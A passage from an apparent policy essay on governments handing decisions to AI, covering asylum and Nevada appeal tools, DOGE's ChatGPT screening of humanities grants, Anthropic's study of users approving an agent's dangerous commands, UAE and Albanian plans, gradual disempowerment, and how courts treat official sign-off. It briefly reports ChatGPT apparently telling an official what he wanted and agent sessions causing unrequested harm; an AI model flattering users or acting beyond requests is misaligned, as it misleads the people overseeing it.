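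All asylum decision-makers now have the search tool, according to the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The summary tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally" when a minister gave an undated answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. According to another answer, given to MPs in April 2026 and published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), officers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That is true in that the tool produces no decision. But the summary on Ana Ruiz's screen didn't decide Daniel Marsh's case either, and he still lost money because it left out his sister's letter.

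### Draft rulings in Nevada

Nevada uses a Google-run tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. After a state employee called a referee holds the hearing, the tool reviews the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve.

In an early report in The Nevada Independent, an official said that work on an unemployment appeal took three hours on average and that the software could issue a ruling in five minutes. The outlet's later article, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals*, adds 10 to 30 minutes for human review. If these figures are right, the average appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes, saving the state well over two hours. But the state now says that the work takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours without AI, so the tool may slow down the simplest appeals.

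The contract requires the software to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. To get 98 per cent of final rulings right, referees would have to correct 80 of those 100 without introducing errors into the correct drafts. In the state's tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director says that both faults have been fixed and that the state wants an accuracy rate somewhat above 90 per cent.

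A Nevada referee has a large advantage over Ruiz because she has heard the witnesses. She can form a view of the case before she sees the draft, and half an hour may be enough for her to notice that the draft contradicts what she heard. The advantage shrinks if the hearing was weeks ago or if someone else checks the draft.

In a submission to NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada argues that the tool applies the law more consistently and frees referees for "critical analysis" and legal interpretation. The second claim seems at odds with having the tool draft the ruling, since a referee interprets the law largely by working out how it applies to the evidence she heard.

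The Nevada Independent's opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* says that the state has since rolled out the tool and that claimants cannot opt out. The review times and the accuracy standard don't show what share of the drafts' errors the referees catch. Nevada could estimate that share by having a second referee decide a random sample of the same appeals without seeing the drafts.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

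In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, together worth over $100 million. The federal judge's ruling in the case that followed, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes in unusual detail how officials used a language model.

The endowment's staff had rated its grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

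ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, saying the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. There isn't enough in the record to tell whether she was right, and asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined term would produce many strange answers anyway. The ruling gives examples of bad classifications but no error rate.

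The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, held the formal authority over the grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he saw that some made no sense. He emailed Fox that those grants should continue, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them.

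The endowment's chair had normally approved what others prepared. Earlier chairs had accepted the advisory council's recommendations on new grants more than 90 per cent of the time, because they trusted the experts who reviewed the applications. This did not mean that they had lost control. The best evidence that McDonald had lost control is that he objected and nothing changed.

McMahon found that DOGE staff had decided which grants to cancel, although they had no legal power to do so. ChatGPT's answers may have changed few outcomes. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. A senior official at the endowment also testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they wanted to cancel any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT did give them a reason to cancel each grant, far faster than a panel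 of scholars could have read the applications.

This kind of use can also be hard to trace from outside. Anyone who had seen only the notices would have concluded that the acting chairman had decided. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. The evidence about ChatGPT emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

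Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the grant cancellations. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a law firm's account, quotes her calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", whose use did not excuse what the government had done.

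### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

The best figures on approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running code, has a manual mode in which it asks the user's permission before certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a piece of work.

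Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97 per cent could reflect good judgement. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the vendor replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

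An automated check that Anthropic was testing as a replacement for these requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, so the human step would have added about half a percentage point.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with repeated approval becoming a habit. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session.

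Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, in which the automated check replaces most requests for approval. It also reports figures for real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky projects.

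The 13.6 per cent comes from software users, so it is not an estimate of how many errors a caseworker would catch. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a caseworker whose name goes on the decision. But a dangerous command may be easier to recognise than a missing letter. A programmer who starts an AI agent can also usually stop it, and she has no supervisor expecting her to finish forty files by the end of the day.

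The contrast between requests and plans may carry over better, because it comes from users of the same product. A person reading a plan can still change the whole job with a sentence, but by the fiftieth request can do little more than delay it. The 39 per cent figure does not measure how well people find errors, because many of the rejected plans may have been unfinished or not to the user's taste. Still, it suggests that Obi would be more likely to speak up about the weights if the AI agent showed them to her before inviting any bids.

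People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions without having less control over it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study which found that new users let Claude Code proceed without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users granted it more freedom as they gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often during complex tasks. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the work and stepping in. An official could do the same only if she could see the work in progress and knew enough about the case to recognise a mistake.

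### Two governments that announced a handover

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* quotes the prime minister as saying the systems are for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* adds that they are meant to execute decisions "without human intervention".

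The target is vague. Taken literally, it would mean full automation, with no official to sign. But a licensing service might count towards the half if an AI agent decides every application, or if the agent only sorts the forms and an official approves each result. The second arrangement would be easier to introduce under existing laws, and it could produce delegation inversion even though the plan sounds as if officials would no longer sign anything.

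The reported steps since then have been preparatory. In May, according to the Dubai Media Office, the cabinet defined the roles of ministries and federal bodies in the project and launched a large training programme. Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI* describes a workshop where more than 300 officials and specialists from 50 federal bodies began to identify priority services. Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports on another workshop, about the technology and data infrastructure that the plan still needs. These steps suggest that the project is serious, but they do not show that AI agents already decide cases in the UAE.

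Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They argue that an AI agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices, that the cause is hard to trace through a sequence of automated steps, and that citizens then have to prove their innocence. They also object that the government will judge ministries partly by their "speed of adoption", which rewards a ministry for using AI agents whether or not the decisions are good.

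The objection about incentives applies directly to the Emirati plan. The evidence for the other objections comes from older systems, including the Dutch childcare benefits model, Robodebt and software that cut home care in Arkansas. Newer software may avoid some of the old errors. For example, a modern AI agent with access to people's payslips would not need Robodebt's averaging. Newer software will presumably also make new errors, but nobody yet knows how many compared with those it avoids.

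Albania made a more theatrical announcement in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Diella was to oversee all public procurement, and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella's avatar, dressed in traditional costume, addressed parliament the same month.

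Diella had a modest working history. Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*, a news digest, says it had helped issue about 36,600 documents through the government's online portal. Procurement decisions were to pass from ministries to Diella step by step, and legal experts said its status needed clarifying. It is unclear whether Diella has ever decided a tender.

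Later news has been about the people involved with Diella. Charter 97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister*, citing The Washington Post, reports that anti-corruption prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest. They suspect the two of manipulating procurement worth about €7.4 million. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that the affected tenders did not include Diella's development. DW reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing over the use of her face and voice for the avatar.

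These are accusations, and they do not concern anything Diella did, but they expose a gap in Rama's argument. The people who run the software, choose its data and write the tender specifications can take bribes, even if the software cannot. If Obi's AI agent had weighted the warranty at 10 per cent because Calder had paid somebody at the vendor, Calder would still have won, even though every later step was neutral.

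Neither country offers a tested example of an AI agent that runs government cases and hands tasks to officials, and nobody seems to have published a field study of one anywhere else. Governments have shown that language models can shorten reading, draft rulings and supply reasons in bulk. But the expectation that officials will carry out an AI agent's tasks without much scrutiny rests on evidence from older scoring tools, on coding experiments and on reasoning about incentives. Officials could scrutinize the tasks more than expected if the agent answers their questions and shows them the page behind each claim, which the Polish profiling program never did, or less if it gives them a fluent explanation for every mistake.

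### If states come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, considers what might follow if this kind of delegation spread across society, even without a coup or an AI system that seeks power. Its premise is that states serve people partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and officials carry out policy and can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

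Elections and courts could continue, but Kulveit and co-authors expect them to become less effective as government grows too complex for people to follow. They also think changes in the state, the economy and culture would reinforce one another. For example, companies that earned more from AI could lobby for rules that favour it, and people with less economic power would be less able to resist.

An office like Ruiz's would be one small part of this. As with the asylum judges, a government would find it easier to change a threshold than to win over many officials who make the decisions themselves. Officials who object can also leave evidence. McDonald's objection did not save the grants, but his email later helped the court establish who had decided. A process without officials might leave no such email, though it might leave complete software logs, which could be better evidence if a court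 could obtain them.

Critics reply that the argument assumes people would do nothing while this happened. If AI systems reliably served the people who used them, citizens could use them to follow legislation, detect abuses and organise opposition. This objection is strong if capable systems are widely available, but weaker if a government controls the best ones. Knowing about an abuse is also of limited use to people who have lost the means to stop it.

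States also probably look after people for reasons other than needing their work. Many governments support pensioners and severely disabled people who pay little tax. Kulveit and co-authors could answer that these people vote, and have relatives whose work the state does need. Oil states are a rough comparison, because governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxing their citizens. Some are less accountable than other governments of similar wealth, but Norway stayed democratic, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. If the comparison holds, a country whose courts and legislature can already check its government has a better chance of keeping that control as it adopts AI agents.

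The United Arab Emirates will not be a clean test of the argument, because oil already makes its government less dependent on taxing its citizens. A country that relies heavily on income tax would be a better test. If such a country automated much of its administration and its citizens could still overturn decisions and remove governments, that would be evidence against the argument. Falling success rates on appeal would be a warning sign, unless they fell because the decisions had improved.

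## When the law treats a human decision as real

If Daniel Marsh challenged the cut to his housing benefit, he could argue that the decision was wrong because his sister's letter was in the file. He could also argue that Ana Ruiz, who signed the decision, never really made it. Courts and regulators in different countries would treat the second argument very differently. Some look at how far the software determined the result, while others require only that an official with the power to refuse signed the decision.

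### The duty to decide for oneself

English administrative law has long forbidden officials to surrender a decision that Parliament has given them. A classic case is *Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company wanted to extract minerals from farmland and needed the housing minister's permission. His policy was to refuse permission in certain protected areas whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016) quotes the judge's reason for quashing the refusal: "it was not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible."

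The minister was legally entitled to have a policy and to ask for his colleague's opinion. His mistake was to let one objection settle the matter, whatever else was in the file. A manager who told Ruiz to accept every draft would make the same mistake, unless a statute allowed it. The Australian government says its aged care rules do allow it.

The rule is harder to apply to an official who is free to refuse but never does. In the 1970s, the Greater London Council licensed cinemas to show films that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. The Council had never banned a film the Board had passed, but its rules allowed it to. The Court of Appeal held that keeping this veto was enough to avoid an unlawful delegation. An official's decisions would therefore not be unlawful just because she had always agreed with an AI system.

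A later case went further. The Audit Commission, which rated the performance of English councils, lowered any council to "weak" if a separate inspectorate gave its social care zero stars. Ealing council lost its "good" rating this way. Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, describe how Ealing won in the High Court, which held that the commission had let another body dictate the result. The Court of Appeal reversed this three months later. It said the commission must be taken to have adopted the inspectorate's weightings as its own. Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *Curtain falls on Ealing review*, object that the commission had never claimed to have done so. (Cirell had advised Ealing in the case.)

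An agency could use this reasoning to defend a scoring tool, by arguing that when it adopted the tool's weights it also adopted every result they produce. But Hutchings reports that the court distinguished *Lavender* because the inspectorate's weightings were transparent and objective. A published table of points fits that description but a learned model that nobody can interpret does not, so the ruling is more useful to agencies with older tools than to those with newer ones.

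Courts sometimes find that a decision was only a rubber stamp. A judge quashed a temporary traffic order in Leicestershire because the legal officers who approved it had dealt only with the drafting, and nothing showed that they had considered whether the order was a good idea. In Stratford-upon-Avon, the council's cabinet required all newly licensed taxis to be wheelchair accessible without having enough information to form its own judgement. The Court of Appeal held that the cabinet need not study every detail but must know the main arguments.

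The taxi ruling would be Marsh's best precedent, because the summary that Ruiz read left out the fact Marsh's case depended on. Marsh would also need to show that the omission affected the outcome, because courts can refuse a remedy when a flawed procedure made no difference. In the taxi case, the court refused a remedy because the challenge came too late.

### Why English law usually accepts the signature

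Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule has become too permissive to control algorithms, mainly because judges focus on the final decision and largely ignore the choices that led to it.

He gives the example of student visas. A college that accepts a foreign student issues a confirmation, which counts strongly in favour of a visa. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that this handed the Home Secretary's power to colleges, because immigration officers still made the final decision and refused a significant number of applicants who had confirmations. A risk score or a drafted decision could pass the same test if officials sometimes reject it, even if they have no way of evaluating it.

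In 2014, the Home Office asked the company behind an English-language test to find people who had cheated. The company's voice-recognition software flagged 97 per cent of 58,000 results, a figure that Butler calls implausibly high. The Home Office relied on these findings to withdraw thousands of student visas. Because it withdrew the visas itself, a court that checked only whether it had handed the decision over could easily miss the problem.

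The *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 case, treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's own, because no minister could personally make the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to her. Courts rarely question her choice of official unless it is irrational. But it is very doubtful that the principle covers private contractors, so an agency that lets a vendor's software decide alone takes a legal risk. Having an official approve each result can reduce that risk, which gives the agency another reason to add a signature, even if the official can do little to review the case.

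Butler would rather have senior officials make the important design choices. A minister cannot review every case, but she could decide which errors are most important for a system to avoid. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that lowered 39 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. It left teachers' grades for small classes unchanged, which favoured fee-paying schools because their classes tend to be small. Exempting small classes was a single design choice that a minister could have examined.

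The Conservators of the River Cam, in Cambridge, had a policy of prosecuting unlawful punt operators and let their river manager decide whom to prosecute. The English High Court allowed this but said that the Conservators could not delegate the policy itself. If courts applied the same division to software, they might allow fully automated decisions as long as accountable people had settled the rules that matter.

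Butler doubts that judges will develop the law this way. They have usually treated a power as something an official can delegate entirely or not at all, and they give limited weight to how serious the consequences are. In one case, the Court of Appeal held that a minister did not have to approve a breath-testing device personally, although its accuracy affected which drivers the police arrested. It would be hard to persuade a court that a minister must personally approve the threshold in a benefits system.

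The older rules are also less uniform than the leading cases suggest. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* reports that courts usually require officials who follow a policy to remain open to other considerations, but that some courts have let officials apply a policy almost automatically.

### Subdelegation in the United States

In American law, subdelegation means that an agency passes on a power Congress gave it. A leading ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had let state commissions make some of the decisions about which parts of their networks large phone companies had to share with competitors. The court struck this down. It presumed that an agency may pass decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. Outsiders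 may supply facts and advice, but the agency may not rubber-stamp their decisions.

*When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), by a Harvard law professor who was then a clerk, credits the opinion with clarifying a confusing area of law. But software does not fit neatly into either of the opinion's two categories. A system that an agency builds itself resembles a tool its staff use, but if a vendor chose the training data and the thresholds, an outsider has made some of the agency's choices.

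A post on Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2017) argues that machine learning fits within existing American law because governments have long relied on machines, for example to weigh and measure. This argument works well for a tool that estimates a quantity, but whether Marsh's deposits count as income is partly a legal question, which measurement alone can't settle.

A more recent case shows how little review may be enough. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, helps run a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Every quarter, it projects the fund's expenses and adds up the revenue that phone carriers expect. The FCC uses these figures to set the percentage of revenue that carriers must pay, which was 25.2 per cent in early 2022. Opponents of the charge argued that the FCC had given government power to a private body.

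In 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to the FCC's Universal Service Fund. It held that the FCC had kept the final say, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*. SCOTUSblog reports Justice Kagan's reasoning that the FCC, not the company that administers the fund, endorses the projections. Yet a brief in the case, the Reason Foundation's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, points out that the projections take effect automatically if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

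Under that rule, the default takes effect without even a signature. The ruling would help an agency that lets software prepare its figures, but it would help less if the software's draft also decides what the law means, which is closer to the choices the FCC had wrongly given to the states.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An agency could apparently avoid this by adding an official to the process. Costantino's *Public Officials and the Design of Algorithms. Lessons from the Italian Experience* describes an official who formally takes a decision that software has taken in substance, without being able to understand or correct it. Costantino thought Article 22 left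 this kind of decision support unregulated.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed part of this gap. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it had not produced it.

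The judgment applies to public bodies because Article 22 covers them too. If a score counts as the decision, the agency needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A benefits office will usually need such a law. The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, and officials' frequent agreement with the score may not prove that they rely on it too much.

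Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body. The country's employment service had developed a model that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which would influence the help they received. The data protection authority stopped the project in 2020, but a federal court overturned that order, largely because advisers would make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back so that the lower court could establish how far the model's result would determine what advisers did.

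Instructions telling advisers to think for themselves are weak evidence that they actually make the decision. In Poland, job centre staff could correct the profiles but accepted 99.4 per cent of them in the first half-year, so a court could well find that the profile was the decision. The Austrian court had no such record because the authority intervened before the full system went into use.

### Human involvement in Britain, Italy and Canada

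The UK is no longer bound by new EU judgments and has written its own test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act sets no minimum time for a review. Ministers could make the test stricter or looser by specifying in regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

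Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The Act generally allows automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But the agency must tell the person about the decision and let him give his side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights are useful to Marsh, who could resend the letter. It might go unread again if the person who intervened had only two minutes and the same summary.

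Italian judges developed their rules mainly through disputes over teachers' jobs. An algorithm had assigned teachers to schools across the country, and some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home without respecting their preferences. In April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that software can help with large standardised procedures, but required the agency to make the algorithm's rules understandable and open to full review by a judge. Costantino notes that no official had intervened in the teachers' case, and concludes that officials must be able to understand an algorithm and ask for its correction.

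A second ruling, in December 2019, went further by requiring a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated result. This is a higher standard than a signature, because the person must be able to tell when a result is wrong. The ruling also required agencies to prevent discriminatory results.

In *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, Primerano (2026) describes an algorithm's technical rules as discretion that the agency exercises in advance. On this view, an agency that uses software limits its own later choices and makes them easier to predict and check. This account fits fixed rules better than a learned model, because the agency may not have foreseen how the model would treat a particular case.

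The Italian Council of State says in *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026), its answers to a questionnaire, that private assessors' conclusions do not bind the administration. If an unfavourable report leads an agency to refuse or withdraw a subsidy, the applicant usually challenges both the report and the decision. Marsh would benefit from a similar right to challenge the draft as well as the letter that Ruiz signed.

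Canada's Federal Court took a different approach in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). An Iranian businessman who had been refused a work permit to start a company in Canada argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision. The immigration department had used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays applicants' information and helps officers process applications. The department says Chinook does not use AI. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision. He added that the court had to decide whether the result was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI was involved, because doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

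The judge was referring to the substance of the result, not to who had decided it. Under his approach, a court accepts the officer's signature without examining how long she spent on the case or how often she disagreed with the software. This can still protect someone whose file contains evidence that was ignored, but it gives less protection to someone who receives a plausible refusal that the officer never thought about, or whose application reached her in a misleading form.

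### The American "principal basis" test

US agencies must also classify their own AI systems. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then assess the system's likely effects, train staff, let people appeal and accept public comments. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

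Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this definition to avoid the safeguards. The memorandum presumes that some kinds of use are high-impact. In its published inventory of AI systems, the department listed several tools that fell under this presumption but decided they were not high-impact because staff did not rely fully on the output. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that has repeatedly sued the Trump administration, but presents the article as her personal view.

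One entry covers Anduril's surveillance towers. Their software detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents when it classifies something as a person. The department does not class the towers as high-impact because, it says, the software only signals the presence of something it has been trained to recognise. This reason is based on how little the output contains and does not mention review by an agent, although Froude describes human review as the department's general defence.

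Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This is a strong point about sending agents to a place, but the department could say that agents making an arrest rely mainly on what they find when they arrive. The dispute therefore depends partly on which action one considers, and the memorandum covers actions as well as decisions. Sending armed agents to stop someone can have a significant effect even if they make no arrest.

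She also argues, more generally, that people cannot disregard an output once they have seen it. That is often true, but it would make the test too broad, since almost anything officials read influences them somewhat. A better reply is that staff who don't rely fully on an output can still rely on it heavily, and the memorandum's wording allows for this. It refers to "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. An agent's own judgement may be one and the software's output another.

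### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the conditions under which people supervise an AI system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide whether someone can receive or keep essential benefits, or must repay them. A system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt from these duties if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only does preparatory work, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

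Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that develop the systems. They must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 applies to the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving a caseworker an override button but no understanding of the system would not meet this standard.

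These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already had into compliance. For now, someone in Marsh's position in the EU would have to rely on data protection law and national administrative law.

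### One official under eight tests

Suppose Ruiz receives 1,000 drafts, spends two minutes on each and approves 980, including Marsh's. She can reject any draft but must give written reasons. She can open the full file but normally reads only the summary. The table places her office in each legal system. The results are predictions because no court has ruled on these facts.

| Test | What matters | Probable result | What could change it |
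|---|---|---|---|
| English rule in *Lavender* | Whether Ruiz kept the final say and applied her mind to the case | She decided | An order to accept every draft, or proof that she lacked the main facts |
| US rule on subdelegation | Whether the agency kept the final say | The agency decided | Proof that it rubber-stamped a vendor's policy choices |
| EU law after SCHUFA | Whether she draws strongly on the draft | The software probably decided | Evidence that she forms her own view |
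| UK Act of 2025 | Whether her involvement is meaningful | Uncertain, but probably not meaningful | Regulations that define it, or evidence of real checking |
| Italian Council of State | Whether a person can check and refute the result | Probably inadequate | More time, and rules she can understand |
| Canadian ruling in *Haghshenas* | Whether the result is reasonable on the record | She decided, but Marsh may win | The letter missing from the record |
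| US "principal basis" test | Whether the draft is a principal basis for cutting benefits | High-impact | A waiver, or a narrow reading by the agency |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Whether she has the competence, authority and support to oversee the system | Probably a breach by her agency | Training and enough time to use her powers |

Her 20 rejections help the agency under the English and American delegation rules, because they show that she could refuse and sometimes did. Under the SCHUFA test, the 980 approvals matter more, though they are not conclusive on their own. Her reviews took about 33 hours in total, while full checks of 45 minutes each would have taken 750 hours. She can hardly have formed an independent view of many files in that time, unless most were very simple.

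In Britain, Ruiz's signature could count as a real decision under the older rule but not under the Act. A judge might find that she had not surrendered her decision, but that her involvement was not meaningful. The older rule protects Parliament's choice of decision-maker, while the Act gives Marsh rights against automated processing.

Marsh's chance of getting his money back depends on more than who decided. Under the Canadian approach, he could win because the letter was in the record and the decision made no sense given what it said. Under the SCHUFA approach, he could show that the software had decided and still lose if a law authorised the system, set adequate safeguards and led to a correct result. A claimant with an obvious error in his file may therefore do better under a test that accepts the official's signature.

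He would also have trouble proving the facts. His letter has Ruiz's name on it but doesn't mention the two minutes or the 980 approvals. As in the American humanities grants case, such evidence may emerge only if a judge orders a fuller search. English public bodies have a duty to be candid with the court, but Ruiz's agency can disclose her review times only if it has recorded them. Article 26 will require users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but those logs record how the system operated and may not show whether Ruiz ever opened the file.

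## Whether officials' judgement can be restored

A court that finds Ana Ruiz never really decided Daniel Marsh's case can send it back to her office. But if she gets the same draft, the same summary and the same twelve minutes, she will probably sign again.

Green thinks most policies demand too much of the officials who are supposed to check software's decisions. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people cannot do the checking these policies rely on, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems they should not use at all.

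Officials who override a system's recommendations can also make matters worse. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. His example of the other flaw comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, as did the police chief, who has himself said that the system is wrong 96 per cent of the time.

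Green would require an agency to write a report showing that a system suits the decision before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, software could do most of the deciding if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but people should decide alone if the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot. In mixed cases, people would stay in charge unless rigorous research showed that the system improved their decisions. An agency that relied on human reviewers would also have to show by experiment that they could do the job, and keep monitoring them.

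The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) likewise urges American states to ask whether to use AI before asking how.

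Approval takes time, and councillors may understand the software no better than Ruiz understands her drafts. It also comes too early to help Marsh, because a council could have approved a good report on the benefits software without anyone foreseeing his sister's scanned letter.

The best argument for keeping individual review is that a person looking at one case can notice a fact that nobody planned for. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. Review may also have purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, treats human oversight as a means to fairness and notes that specialists often justify it as protecting human autonomy.

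The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green accepts that nobody knows how far better design could improve oversight. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, concluded that agencies should use human monitors only where such monitors have proved effective in the case at hand. This seems right, provided that an agency that wants to remove its reviewers also has to show that its decisions don't get worse.

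### How professionals respond to good and bad advice

Many experiments on oversight use students or online volunteers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Twelve times, each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already taken an arithmetic test and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

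About a third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so they could see that the AI lowered women's grades.

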